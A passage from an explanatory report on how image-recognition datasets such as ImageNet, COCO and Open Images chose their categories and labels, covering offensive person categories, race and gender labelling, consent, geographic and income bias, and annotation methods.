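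In other cases, the images don't reflect a distinction that WordNet makes. WordNet defines "sunglass", in the singular, as a lens for focusing the sun's rays to start a fire. ImageNet's pictures for this category show ordinary sunglasses, which have their own category. One object can also be part of another, as a space bar is part of a computer keyboard.

To find such cases, Kisel and colleagues grouped categories in which a model had made many errors, then went through the groups by hand and identified 151 problematic categories in 48 groups. They also tested OpenCLIP, a model that matches pictures to written category names, on the validation images, which researchers normally use for testing. It was right for 73.5 per cent of the images in the problematic categories and 86.6 per cent in the others. The gap partly reflects how the team searched, since categories that are hard for one model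 tend to be hard for another, but the category list itself clearly caused some of the errors.

"Laptop" and "notebook" are the plainest case, because people now use the two words interchangeably. When Kisel and colleagues ran OpenCLIP on the training images labelled "laptop", it answered "laptop" for 35.8 per cent and "notebook" for 44.6 per cent. Under the usual metric the second group counts as wrong. A user who doesn't need the distinction can merge the two categories and recalculate the error:

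error after merging = (1/n) × Σ [g(f(xᵢ)) ≠ g(yᵢ)]

Here g replaces each category with the group it belongs to, and the bracket is 1 if the two groups differ and 0 if they match. Merging categories never raises the error, since it removes confusions within a group and adds none. With the model's answers unchanged, the share counted as correct rises from 35.8 to 80.4 per cent for the "laptop" images and from 65.8 to 83.0 per cent for the "notebook" images.

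Missing categories are harder to deal with. The synset for the black-footed ferret, a wild American species, also contains the plain word "ferret", which most people use for the pet. The challenge list has no separate category for pet ferrets. Kisel and colleagues had an expert relabel the 50 validation images labelled "black-footed ferret", and only one showed the wild species, while 80 per cent showed domestic ferrets. A wildlife agency could easily take a good result in this category as evidence that a model recognises the wild animal, when the result mostly measures how well the model recognises pets.

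### COCO: children, votes and 272 candidates

*Microsoft COCO* (Lin, Maire and colleagues, 2014) gives the fullest account of how a category list was chosen. The COCO ("Common Objects in Context") dataset has 328,000 photographs, mainly of everyday scenes. Its annotators drew masks, which follow the outline of each object, rather than boxes. Lin and colleagues wanted categories that were representative of all categories, relevant to practical applications and common enough for a large dataset.

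Lin and colleagues first had to decide what kind of category to include. Because they wanted to outline individual objects, they left out what vision researchers call "stuff", such as sky and grass, which has no clear boundary. They used the words people commonly use for an object, so "dog" rather than "mammal" or "German shepherd". The final list also omits parts of objects, such as faces, hands and wheels, although they expected that including them would benefit many real-world applications.

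The team started with PASCAL VOC's 20 categories and added names of visible objects from a list of the 1,200 most frequently used words, citing a 1996 spelling sourcebook. They also asked several children aged 4 to 8 to name every object they could see, indoors and outdoors. An appendix to the paper gives a somewhat different account, with WordNet and two earlier image datasets, LabelMe and SUN, among the sources. The resulting list had 272 candidate categories, including "super hero costume", "jetpack", "underpants" and "animal crackers", which seem to have come from the children.

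The co-authors then rated every candidate from 1 to 5, based on how common it was, how useful it would be for practical applications and how much it differed from the other categories. They favoured candidates with high votes but kept a balance between broader groups such as animals, vehicles and furniture. They removed categories for which more than 5,000 examples would be hard to obtain. They included all of PASCAL's categories to keep the new dataset compatible with the old one.

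This produced the final list of 91 categories. The forecasts about numbers were mostly right, as 82 of the 91 have more than 5,000 labelled examples. For the 2014 release, however, the team only collected masks for 80 categories. They left out the other 11 for practical reasons:

| Reason for leaving out the masks | Categories |
|---|---|
| Too many examples | Hat, shoe, eyeglasses |
| Ambiguous and difficult to label | Mirror, window, door, street sign |
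| Confusion with another category | Plate (with bowl), desk (with dining table) |
| Too few examples | Blender, hair brush |

Crowd workers needed more than 22 hours to outline 1,000 objects, so outlining every shoe in 328,000 photographs would have been expensive. Still, none of the reasons in the table has to do with usefulness. A household robot needs to find doors, and a driver-assistance system needs to find street signs. Both categories survived a vote in which usefulness counted, but the team then set them aside because they were hard to label, though it did have frisbees and kites outlined.

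### Open Images: categories from another dataset

For Google's Open Images dataset, Kuznetsova, Rom and colleagues reversed the usual order and collected the photographs first. In *The Open Images Dataset V4* (2018), they describe taking about 9.2 million openly licensed pictures from Flickr without searching for particular objects. They say this avoids "an initial design bias" about what the dataset should contain. That claim is fair for the choice of photographs. Nobody searched for dogs, for example, so the number of dogs depends mainly on how often Flickr's users photographed them.

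Kuznetsova and colleagues selected 19,794 categories from those already in JFT, a much larger dataset that Google uses internally. They range from "animal" to "Pembroke welsh corgi" and include events such as "birthday", materials such as "leather" and scenes such as "love". Smits and Wevers explain that an algorithm generated JFT's labels from web pages, the links between them and user feedback. About 2,000 of JFT's categories had fewer than 20 images each.

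Nobody could check 9 million pictures against nearly 20,000 categories by hand, so models trained on JFT suggested labels and people confirmed or rejected them. An object went unlabelled if JFT had no category for it or if the models failed to suggest the right one. The design bias that Kuznetsova and colleagues kept out of their choice of photographs can therefore return through the labels.

For the detection task, they picked 600 object categories that had a clear extent and that they "deemed important". They do not explain what made a category important, or to whom. The 600 include animals, clothing, vehicles, food, furniture and sports equipment.

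### How much practical use mattered

Smits and Wevers conclude that the choice of categories in these six datasets depended on which pictures were easy to download, which objects a short text could name without ambiguity, and the makers' loose ideas about practical applications, rather than on any general idea of what there is to see in the world. They consider the process more chaotic than some critics of ImageNet have assumed.

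The original papers contain evidence of the first two influences. One example is the categories dropped from Caltech 256 and COCO, and another is "potted plant". The ImageNet organisers wanted to keep as many of PASCAL's categories as possible in their detection list, but annotators had found it hard to agree on what counted as a potted plant. The organisers therefore replaced it with "flower pot", which is easier to define but does not mean the same thing.

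The third influence has less support. Fei-Fei and colleagues mention no practical use when they describe their search through the dictionary, and Everingham and colleagues justify PASCAL's categories by the research those categories would encourage. Russakovsky and colleagues do give the ImageNet challenge a practical purpose, helping people retrieve photographs and labeling them automatically, but they do not mention it when they explain how they chose the 1,000 categories. Of the six teams, only COCO's clearly made usefulness a criterion for individual categories.

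Earlier datasets had at least as much influence. Cars, motorbikes, bicycles and people were PASCAL's first categories in 2005, when the organisers were working with data that others had already annotated. COCO and ImageNet's detection list later included them for continuity with PASCAL. Continuity helps researchers compare results over the years, but it can also make a choice of convenience last for decades. The datasets also had some makers in common, such as Perona, who worked on both Caltech datasets and COCO.

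COCO's vote is the best evidence that dataset makers considered applications, but it also shows most clearly how limited that thinking was. Lin and colleagues rated "usefulness for practical applications" without naming a user, a place or a decision that a model would support. One voter may have had a household robot in mind and another a search engine for holiday photographs. Each candidate got a single rating for frequency, usefulness and diversity together, so readers cannot tell from the published order how much usefulness counted. The appendix, which refers readers to the main text for details, describes the aim of the vote as a diverse and "computationally challenging" set and does not mention applications.

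This criticism is weaker for datasets meant to exercise a general ability, which need variety more than any particular object. Their makers also had good reason to avoid categories with few pictures or vague boundaries, because scores on them would have been unreliable. Problems arise when someone uses a result on these categories to predict performance in an application that depends on different distinctions.

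Suppose a bus company wants cameras at its stops to alert drivers when a waiting passenger will need the wheelchair ramp. COCO contains street scenes with many people and buses, but it has no wheelchair category. "Wheelchair" was one of the 272 candidates that Lin and colleagues considered, and they do not give reasons for individual rejections. Under COCO's rules, "person" is the correct label for both a wheelchair user and somebody standing next to them, so a model can get a perfect score on the dataset without distinguishing the two.

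The company could recalculate the score with "car", "bus" and "truck" merged into "vehicle", using the formula above, but no formula can pick out the people who need the ramp, because the labels do not distinguish them from other people. Someone would have to go back to the pictures. COCO has five written captions for each image, so the company could find some examples by searching them for the word "wheelchair". It would then have to outline the wheelchairs itself, and probably photograph many more at its own stops. COCO could still be useful for pre-training, since the system has to find the people at the stop before it can check for wheelchairs.

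## How categories for people were chosen and contested

COCO's annotators gave everyone in a photograph the same label, "person". The full ImageNet collection divided people into 2,832 categories, including "beekeeper", "philanthropist" and "orphan", and many face datasets sorted people by race and gender. A mistaken label can insult or harm someone, and many of the labels describe things a photograph cannot show. The intended use of a category therefore matters even more for people than for boats or dogs.

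### Nouns from WordNet as labels for people

ImageNet's makers took their categories for people from WordNet, whose nouns under "person" include jobs, nationalities, religions, family relations and insults. In 2009 they removed entries whose definitions carried a warning such as "derogatory" or "slur". *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019), written partly by people who had helped build ImageNet, reports that this filter missed many offensive entries.

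ImageNet's original aim was to support better tools for indexing, retrieving and organising images. That is a reason to build a large collection, but it does not explain why a model should be able to tell a "snob" from a "debtor". The categories came from WordNet, so nobody had to justify including them.

Crawford and Paglen's *Excavating AI* drew public attention to the results in September 2019. ImageNet had a picture of a child in sunglasses under "failure, loser" and one of a young man drinking beer under "alcoholic". It also had separate categories for assistant and associate professors, who look no different.

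Crawford and Paglen argue that a dataset like this assumes every concept has a visible essence that all its examples share. For a word such as "kleptomaniac", the assumption comes close to physiognomy, the discredited practice of reading character from faces. They also argue that deleting offensive terms or balancing the pictures cannot make any set of categories neutral, because somebody always decides what the pictures mean.

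The first argument is hard to dispute for the category "kleptomaniac," but it is weaker for "scuba diver," because scuba divers usually wear the equipment. The second may well be true of every dataset, so it does little to help a developer choose between two lists of categories. The developer still has to ask which distinctions the application needs and whether they are visible in images.

Crawford and Paglen trained a model on the person categories alone to show what it would learn from the labels, and put it online as *ImageNet Roulette*. It detected the faces in pictures that visitors uploaded and gave each one a label, often an insulting one. They called the project a provocation and, according to The Art Newspaper (2019), took it offline after 27 September, saying that it had achieved its aims. The project showed what a model learns from these labels, but not how many working systems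 had been trained on them.

### What the ImageNet team removed

The ImageNet team started its own review a year before the essay appeared and disabled downloads of the full collection in January 2019. Yang and colleagues applied two tests to the person categories.

For the first test, twelve graduate students in their department marked each category as safe, sensitive or offensive. "Sensitive" labels were those that could cause offence if applied inappropriately, and the examples in the instructions included "Asian", "Christian" and "woman". Students who were unsure about a category were to mark it as unsafe. The Art Newspaper reports that they found 438 offensive and 1,155 sensitive categories.

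For the second test, crowd workers rated how easily each remaining term brought an image to mind, from 1 (very hard) to 5 (very easy). Yang and colleagues recommended against training models on any category with an average below 4. "Hobbyist" scored 1.20 and "bookworm" 3.77, while "cashier" passed with 4.20 and "skier" with 4.50.

| Result of the two tests | Categories | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe (offensive or sensitive) | 1,593 | 600,040 |
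| Safe, but hard to picture | 1,081 | 443,547 |
| Safe and easy to picture | 158 | 133,697 |
| All person categories | 2,832 | 1,177,284 |

Yang and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the second test, which is that people can imagine something without being able to identify it in a photograph. "Daughter" got a perfect 5, although nothing visible distinguishes daughters from other women and girls. The workers also gave low ratings to words they probably did not know, such as "cotter" (a Scottish peasant), which scored 1.70, compared with 3.36 for "peasant".

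Yang and colleagues then tested whether models also classified the easily pictured categories more accurately. They trained a standard model on 143 of the safe categories, with 700 pictures of each, and tested it on another 200 of each. It correctly classified 63.8 per cent of the pictures in categories rated at least 4 and 53.0 per cent in the others. The correlation between rating and accuracy was only 0.23, so the ratings account for about 5 per cent of the variation in accuracy (0.23² ≈ 0.05).

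The category "ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times, was an exception. It had a rating of 2.5, but the model reached 89 per cent accuracy on it. This score was misleading because the model had learned to recognise old objects. The search engines had returned many pictures of ancient artefacts, some with no people in them, and annotators had accepted them.

In a statement on ImageNet's website, Yang and colleagues stressed that even a safe label may be impossible or unethical to infer from a picture. They thought that identifying swimmers might be justified for safety monitoring, but that anyone classifying people should consider the ethics of each use separately. They could not do this for ImageNet, which had no particular application, so they excluded anything that might cause harm in some application. An earlier round of ratings had included the sensitive categories, and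 a comparison of the two rounds suggests that about 60 of those the team excluded were easy to picture.

ImageNet (2021) later announced the removal of 2,702 person categories from the full dataset. If the total was still 2,832, this left 130, fewer than the 158 that had passed both tests. The announcement does not explain the difference. The 1,000 challenge categories did not change.

### The withdrawal of Tiny Images

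Other datasets had used WordNet in the same way. In *Tiny images*, Torralba, Fergus and Freeman (2007) described a collection of 73 million pictures, each reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. They wanted to know how small a picture can be before people stop recognising its contents. They also wanted to know whether a very simple recognition method, which compares a new picture with the most similar ones in the collection, works when the collection is big enough.

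Torralba and colleagues had two research questions that called for pictures of nearly everything, so they sent all 75,378 of WordNet's non-abstract nouns to seven search engines and stored the results. They had stated their research purpose clearly, but it did not depend on any particular noun, so they could have left out the slurs on the list and lost almost nothing.

Prabhu and Birhane (2020) reported in *Large Datasets* that the categories in 80 Million Tiny Images included racist and misogynistic terms. Nine derogatory terms were each used to label more than a thousand images, according to Biometric Update's *MIT AI training dataset pulled down for racist, sexist, vulgar labels*. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which hosted the dataset, withdrew it permanently and asked researchers to delete their copies.

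In a statement reproduced in The Next Web's *MIT removes huge dataset* (2020), MIT blamed the automated collection procedure and said the dataset was too large, and its pictures too small, for manual inspection to guarantee the removal of every offensive image. That is a good reason not to attempt a repair picture by picture, but the category names were text, and a team could have searched all 75,000 for known slurs. Twelve students had gone through 2,832 names for ImageNet. Torralba said afterwards that the laboratory should have screened the labels by hand.

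### Whether models had learned the person categories

Smits and Wevers think that Crawford and Paglen overstate the political intention behind ImageNet's categories. They also object that almost no algorithm trained on ImageNet uses the person categories, because the category lists for the ImageNet challenge leave them out. The only exceptions among the 1,000 classification categories are scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. Crawford and Paglen acknowledge that researchers typically used ImageNet to recognise objects.

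The objection is correct for the many models trained only on the challenge data, because those models cannot output the label "kleptomaniac". But Google's researchers, among others, pre-trained versions of their Vision Transformer, an influential 2020 model, on the full collection's roughly 21,000 categories. Developers who adapt a pre-trained model normally replace its list of labels, so the insults would not reappear in its output. It is less clear whether the model's visual features would keep any trace of them.

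The categories also spread to other datasets. Prabhu and Birhane found that Tencent ML-Images, a collection of 18 million pictures, contained at least 315 of the 1,593 categories that the ImageNet team had flagged, including "bad person" and "mamma's boy".

A dataset can also raise problems about people even if it has no categories for them. Prabhu and Birhane ran face-analysis programs on the challenge images and found at least 101,070 people in 83,436 pictures. The programs estimated that there were nearly three times as many men as women, and that the women were on average almost eight years younger. Prabhu and Birhane used these estimates to decide where to look more closely, then identified by hand 62 pictures that were pornographic or appeared to have been taken without the woman's consent. These were in categories such as "bikini" and "miniskirt", so a review of the category names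 would have missed them.

Prabhu and Birhane's figures for gender and age are rough, and they call classifying gender by appearance "scientifically flawed". Their count of pictures with people is probably far too low. Yang, Yau and colleagues later marked the faces in the ImageNet challenge data for *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* and found that 243,198 pictures, or 17 per cent, contained at least one face.

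Smits and Wevers' objection therefore implies that the person categories can have done only limited damage through the most common models. It does not address the criticisms that ImageNet's makers labelled people in ways that served no stated use and used their photographs without asking.

### Race and gender as answers and as groups

Race and gender labels are a different case, because dataset makers added them deliberately. Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues (2020), in *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity*, examined the documentation of 92 image databases for facial analysis. This study came before the one of 113 datasets and had a largely different team. They identified the databases from mentions in machine learning papers on facial analysis.

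The makers said their databases were mainly for recognising individuals, labelling and classifying images, and providing diversity for training and evaluation. The category "woman" has a different function in each. A phone can recognise its owner without classifying anyone as a woman, so the label only describes who is in the test set. For a program that chooses advertisements for passers-by, "woman" may be the output. In a fairness test, the label defines a group whose error rate researchers compare with that of another group.

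The vast majority of dataset makers cited no source for their race or gender categories and did not document how annotators assigned them. They rarely treated the categories as needing justification. Gender was usually "male" or "female", and race categories followed no consistent scheme.

UTKFace, a University of Tennessee dataset of more than 20,000 faces, labels each person with an age, one of two genders, and one of five races: White, Black, Asian, Indian or "Others". According to Crawford and Paglen, its makers suggested using it for tasks including face detection, age estimation and age progression (predicting how a face will look when it is older). None of these requires a model to identify anyone's race. Race labels could still help researchers check whether age estimates are equally accurate for everyone, but "Others" would be a poor group for this because it combines people who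 may have little in common.

Dataset documentation is poor enough that researchers can overlook each other's work. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) mentions a team that presented its face datasets as only the second resource with race labels, when at least four others already existed, including UTKFace and a version of Labeled Faces in the Wild.

IBM said its Diversity in Faces dataset was meant to make face recognition fairer and more accurate, after critics had shown that the company's software often failed on people with darker skin. IBM labelled nearly a million Flickr photographs with age, gender, skin colour, and measurements of facial symmetry and skull shape. Crawford and Paglen object that skull measurements have a long history in race science, and that three crowd workers' guesses are a weak basis for labelling anyone's age or gender. A stated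 purpose therefore does not guarantee suitable categories, but it does let critics judge whether the categories serve that purpose. IBM has since withdrawn the dataset.

### Do datasets agree about race?

Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, tested whether a developer would get similar results from different datasets that share a category such as "South Asian". They compared FairFace, BFW, RFW and LAOFIW, four datasets for fairness research that all use the categories Black, White, East Asian and South Asian, sometimes under slightly different names.

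Khan and Fu trained a separate program on each dataset to predict its race labels. They treated each program as an approximation of the rules that the dataset's annotators had followed, and ran it on the other datasets. The accuracy on dataset b of a program trained on dataset a is

accuracy(a, b) = (1/n) × Σ [fₐ(xᵢ) = yᵢ]

where fₐ is the program, xᵢ is one of the n faces in b, and yᵢ is the label that b gives it. The bracket is 1 if the two labels match and 0 if they differ. They also compared the programs' answers for the same face directly, since two programs can agree with each other even where both differ from the label.

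Each dataset had a substantially different system of racial categories, and some categories were consistently less stable than others. Programs trained on the different datasets tended to agree about people who fit racial stereotypes. Among people annotators had labelled White, for example, the programs were most likely to agree about those with blond hair. Khan and Fu also collected a small set of pictures of particular ethnic groups, and the programs did not put some of these groups in the category their geographic origin would suggest.

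The datasets may disagree because their annotators had different ideas about race, or because they contain different people and kinds of photographs under the same racial categories. These explanations are hard to separate. Khan and Fu also split each dataset into three parts and trained a program on each part to see how consistent the dataset is with itself. The parts share annotators and picture sources, so this shows how much disagreement arises within a dataset, but not which explanation accounts for the further disagreement between datasets.

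Either explanation is a problem for fairness tests, because a company could reduce its errors for "South Asian" faces on one dataset and find no improvement on another. Khan and Fu point out that complete agreement between the datasets would not be reassuring either, because they might all share a stereotype. None of the four categories has an obvious place for Indigenous Americans, for many people from the Middle East and North Africa, or for people of mixed descent.

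### A dataset built for an audit

Buolamwini and Gebru avoided racial categories when they built the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark. In *Gender Shades* (2018), they wanted to find out whether commercial programs that classify faces as male or female make more mistakes for some groups than for others. Yang and colleagues cite the benchmark as one of the few datasets collected specifically to avoid the biases of image search engines.

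The benchmark contains portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries gave Buolamwini and Gebru a wide range of skin colours and a relatively large number of women, and the portraits were public. A dermatologist assigned the final skin labels on the Fitzpatrick scale, whose six types describe how skin reacts to sunlight. Buolamwini and Gebru grouped the six types into "lighter" and "darker".

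They tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. IBM's results show why the groups were needed:

| Group | Share of the benchmark | IBM's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 21.3% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 25.0% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 23.3% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 30.3% | 0.3% |

The overall error is the average of the four rates, weighted by the groups' shares:

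0.213 × 34.7 + 0.250 × 12.0 + 0.233 × 7.1 + 0.303 × 0.3 ≈ 12.1 per cent

A customer who saw only the overall result would not have known that the program failed for about one in three darker-skinned women. The same program would have had a better overall result if the test set had included fewer of these women. These figures are for products from 2017. Raji and Buolamwini later repeated the audit and found much lower error rates for darker-skinned women in all three companies' newer versions.

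Skin colour is a more direct category than race for testing whether a program has trouble with dark skin, and it varies widely within any racial category. But a shop can learn very little from formal portraits of politicians about how a program will perform on its security footage. The benchmark also has only two genders, which Buolamwini and Gebru took from the products they were testing. It could reveal unequal errors between the groups it defined, but not errors caused by sorting everyone into two genders. Scheuerman and colleagues cite a separate study in which gender classification consistently performed worse on transgender people.

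The harm from misclassifying someone's gender depends on the application. *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020) lists surveillance, customised advertising and image retrieval among the uses that have attracted interest. An advertising screen that gets someone's gender wrong may only show an irrelevant advertisement. But the social media platform Giggle, as *Facing Identity* (2024) recounts, used face analysis to decide whether users were women before letting them in, so a woman it misclassified was shut out. Even if the program had matched appearance-based labels perfectly, that would not have shown that it could identify women, because the labels recorded only how people looked to an annotator.

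In February 2020 Google announced that its Cloud Vision service would stop labelling people as male or female, on the grounds that appearance does not reveal a person's gender. Smits and Wevers contrast this with the ImageNet team, which was adding gender labels at about the same time. Yang and colleagues had crowd workers record the perceived gender, skin colour and age of people in 13,900 pictures. On average, 6.2 per cent of the pictures in a category were labelled "dark" for skin colour, compared with 66.4 per cent in the category "rapper".

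The two decisions are compatible because Google's labels were answers that customers could act on, while Yang and colleagues wanted to know who was missing from a dataset. They did not publish the labels for individual pictures, since a wrong one could distress the person shown, and instead proposed a tool for rebalancing the categories. As a result, other researchers could not use the labels to compare a model's errors across groups.

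### Asking the people in the pictures

Dataset makers could avoid some of this guesswork by asking people to describe themselves, but they would first have to contact them. Prabhu and Birhane list six large collections, including ImageNet and Open Images, and report no images with consent in any of them.

For its Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), Sony AI had participants report their own pronouns, age group and ancestry. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang et al., 2025) describes the dataset, which contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. The participants consented, were paid and can withdraw their images later. The dataset's stated purpose is to test for bias in tasks such as detecting faces, verifying identities and estimating body pose.

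The dataset also labels visible details, which can help explain why a model performs differently across groups. Some models were less accurate for people who use "she/her" pronouns, and Xiang and colleagues traced part of this gap to the greater variety of hairstyles among those people. A developer can check how much hairstyles vary in pictures from the intended application without guessing anybody's gender.

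Self-reported categories are not the best choice for every test. Khan and Fu cite the argument that people are affected by the race others believe them to be. A test of whether a recruitment program treats applicants differently by apparent race may therefore need observers' judgements of race. A test of a camera in poor light needs a measure of skin colour.

FHIBE's breadth also limits what it can show about any one place. It has an average of about 24 people per country. If a face verification program failed for 10 per cent of 24 people, the standard error would be about six percentage points:

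√(0.1 × 0.9 / 24) ≈ 0.06

A bank that wanted to know how often the program would reject its customers in one of those countries would need many more faces from that country.

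## Where the images come from and how they are labelled

Most large vision datasets consist of photographs collected from the web, though Sony AI paid people for pictures of themselves. Everingham and colleagues, who organised the 2007 PASCAL VOC challenge, took all their pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr and called the result "unbiased". They meant that nobody had taken the photographs for object recognition research. Smits and Wevers quote the claim critically but leave out this qualification, which follows it in the original.

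In that limited sense the claim is correct, and the change improved the data. The previous year's dataset included pictures that Microsoft researchers had taken to show particular objects, so the objects tended to be large, well lit and in the centre. In earlier datasets, "person" had practically meant "pedestrian". The Flickr pictures also show people riding horses and sitting on buses, and some of the motorcycles are just part of a street scene.

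People take and share photographs for their own purposes. When Everingham and colleagues downloaded Flickr pictures without search words, they got mostly party scenes. Family holidays and birthdays are popular subjects, and many other objects appear only because they were near the people. The finished dataset has 9,218 labelled people and 421 dining tables. These proportions are reasonable for a program that sorts family albums, but a program for a warehouse or bus depot would need a different mixture.

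### From a search word to a picture in the dataset

PASCAL's organisers listed words they associated with each of their 20 categories. For "sheep" these included "fleece", "lamb" and "baa", and for "chair" they included "office" and "living room". They hoped the broader words would return scenes that happened to contain a chair, as well as pictures of chairs. A program then chose a search at random, requested 100,000 matches from Flickr, downloaded one of them at random and started again. It collected 500,000 photographs in a few hours. Annotators looked at 44,269 of these and kept 9,963, or 22.5 per cent.

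Each step removed something:

| Step | What it removed |
|---|---|
| Flickr users choose what to upload | Things that people seldom photograph or share |
| The organisers search for English words | Pictures without a matching description |
| Flickr lists the newest matches first | Older pictures, if a search has very many matches |
| A program deletes duplicates | Identical and nearly identical pictures |
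| Annotators select pictures | Pictures with none of the 20 categories, or with objects that they could not label confidently |
| An organiser marks objects as "difficult" | Small, dark or partly hidden objects, from the scoring only |

The organisers downloaded the pictures from Flickr in January 2007, and the order of the search results left the dataset with an unexpectedly large number of Christmas trees. The next year, the organisers added random dates to their searches.

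Random dates can correct for the season but not for the period in which people used Flickr. Smits and Wevers note that users uploaded 4.3 million images a day to Flickr in 2010, and that much of this traffic later moved to Instagram and Snapchat. COCO and Open Images also rely on Flickr. Three of the six datasets that Smits and Wevers studied have a category for the iPod, a music player that has since largely disappeared. A model trained on these datasets may recognize the objects in a 2008 living room better than those in a present-day one.

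Models lost no points for missing objects marked "difficult", because the organisers did not want nearly unrecognisable examples to distort the comparison between methods. That is sensible in a competition, but a car also has to detect pedestrians in the dark, and the published score leaves out many such cases.

### Countries, languages and incomes

Web photographs also come disproportionately from a few countries. Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017), in *No Classification without Representation*, used web addresses and accompanying text to work out where pictures in two datasets came from:

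| | Open Images | ImageNet (full collection) |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures with a known country | About 2 million of 9 million | A smaller share of 14 million |
| United States | More than 32% | About 45% |
| India | 2% | 2.1% |
| China | 1% | 1% |

The percentages apply only to pictures that the team could locate, which may differ from the rest. Shankar and colleagues think such errors are unlikely to change the overall pattern.

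An uneven spread does little harm if an object looks the same everywhere, as a tennis ball does. To see what happens when appearance varies, Shankar and colleagues asked crowd workers in Hyderabad, India, to find web pictures for various labels from a community they identified with. One label was "bridegroom", one of the few kinds of people in the ImageNet challenge. A model trained on ImageNet was far less likely to recognise the bridegrooms in these pictures than those in the standard test set, and it often labelled them "chain mail", a type of armour. In every case the team checked, the face was the part of the picture that had most influenced the model, even though most of the wrong labels were names of clothing.

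The workers found these pictures with web search, which relies partly on image classifiers. The search may therefore have missed the pictures that classifiers most often get wrong, in which case the real gap would be larger. Shankar and colleagues, who worked at Google, do not blame the datasets' makers, who they say had specific purposes. They think problems arise when other people use the data for new purposes.

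The search language also affects which pictures a dataset maker finds. DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019), in *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, searched Flickr for "wedding" and "spices" in English and in Hindi, and got visibly different pictures. ImageNet's makers searched in several languages, but they translated categories that came from an English dictionary, so an object with no English name could not have a category. The photographer's origin may matter too. Foreigners took most of the African pictures examined in *Flickr Africa* (2023), while locals took most of the pictures from the European countries chosen for comparison.

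DeVries and colleagues also tested whether commercial image-recognition services worked equally well on photographs from richer and poorer homes. They used Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household items from 264 homes in 54 countries, which also records each family's income. They ran services from Microsoft, Clarifai, Google, Amazon and IBM, and a model trained on public data, on images of 117 kinds of item. Annotators counted an answer as correct if any of a system's top five predictions matched the label.

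All six systems did worse on pictures from poorer homes. Accuracy was about 10 per cent lower for households with less than $50 a month than for those with more than $3,500. It was about 15 percentage points higher in the United States than in Somalia or Burkina Faso. DeVries and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to items that look different, such as dish soap, and to familiar items in unfamiliar surroundings, such as a toothbrush in a home with no bathroom. All six systems labelled one picture of soap "food". The services were tested in February 2019, so these figures don't show how large the gap is in current products.

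Part of the gap may also come from the labels. Dollar Street names some items by their function, so "refrigerator" can mean a pot used to keep food cool. A system that outputs "pot" has identified the object correctly but is probably scored as wrong. *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (2023) matches Dollar Street's labels to ImageNet's categories, pairing "washing clothes" with "washing machine" and "medication" with "medicine cabinet". If a family washes its clothes in a bucket, the expected label is still "washing machine", and a system that outputs "bucket" is scored as wrong.

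The *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) labels an object's function separately from its name. A picture that Dollar Street files under "bed" now also has the function "object used for sleeping" and the usual name "straw mat". Researchers can use this to distinguish a model that fails to recognise the mat from one that recognises it but does not label it a bed. A shop needs the name to identify products, while a household robot may need the function to find somewhere to put a pillow.

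### Guessing which dataset a picture came from

In 2011, Torralba and Efros trained a program to tell which of several datasets a picture came from, a game they called "Name That Dataset". The program identified the source of new pictures much more often than chance, which it could not have done if the datasets were all fair samples of the visual world. Torralba and Efros also found that models trained on one dataset did poorly on others.

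Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the game with much larger and more varied collections. They trained a model on a million pictures from each of three: YFCC (from Flickr), CC (captioned pictures from the wider web) and DataComp (from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages). The model identified the source of new pictures correctly 84.7 per cent of the time, against 33.3 per cent for guessing. A model with only 7,000 adjustable numbers, a tiny fraction of the usual size, still reached 72.4 per cent.

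To rule out memorisation, Liu and He also split a single collection at random into several pretend datasets. A model could tell these apart only by memorising individual pictures, which soon became impossible as the number of pictures grew. With the real datasets, training on more pictures improved the results on new pictures. The model had therefore learned general differences between the collections, and some of what it learned also helped it recognise objects.

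The results suggest that the source of the pictures matters a great deal. Liu and He tried all 20 ways of choosing three collections from six. Accuracy was above 80 per cent in 16 cases, and the other four were the combinations that contain both DataComp and LAION, which both come from Common Crawl.

The game makes it hard to defend the idea that a large enough collection is neutral. It cannot show which dataset is most realistic, since a program can tell two collections apart even if both are poor samples. It also doesn't measure how much the differences would matter to a user.

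### What ImageNet's annotators were asked

ImageNet's makers took each picture's proposed label from the search that returned it. For the category "whippet", they searched for the word, its synonyms and combinations such as "whippet dog". They gave every picture that came back the proposed label "whippet" before anyone had looked at it (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020, *From ImageNet to Image Classification*).

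The makers then showed the pictures in a grid to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers saw a definition of the category with links to Wikipedia, and selected every picture that contained the object. The makers told them to ignore other objects in the picture. A picture entered the dataset if a convincing majority of workers selected it, and the threshold varied by category.

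The workers were therefore answering "Is there a whippet in this picture?" rather than "What is in this picture?" They did not know the other categories, including any for similar breeds. They could reject a label but not replace it with a better one.

Tsipras and colleagues tested how much the question matters, using 10,000 pictures from the validation set, ten for each category. They took the original label and the five best guesses of ten models, which gave about 14 possible labels per picture. First they asked new workers the original yes-or-no question about each label separately. They recorded the selection frequency:

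selection frequency = workers who accepted the label / workers who were asked about it

For nearly 40 per cent of the pictures, workers accepted another label at least as often as ImageNet's. They sometimes accepted up to ten labels for a picture in which they saw only one object. In a second round, workers saw the most plausible labels side by side and chose one for each object. They selected far fewer labels this time, so much of the earlier confusion came from how the question was asked.

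The second round also showed that 2,156 of the 10,000 pictures, or 22 per cent, contained objects from at least two ImageNet categories. In 650 of these, most workers thought the main object was not the labelled one. Kisel and colleagues similarly estimate that 15 to 21 per cent of pictures contain several objects. Their most extreme example is labelled "computer mouse" and shows objects from at least 11 other categories, including a keyboard, a printer and a desk.

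With one permitted answer, a model that says "desk" for this picture is wrong. A more lenient metric accepts any object that is really there:

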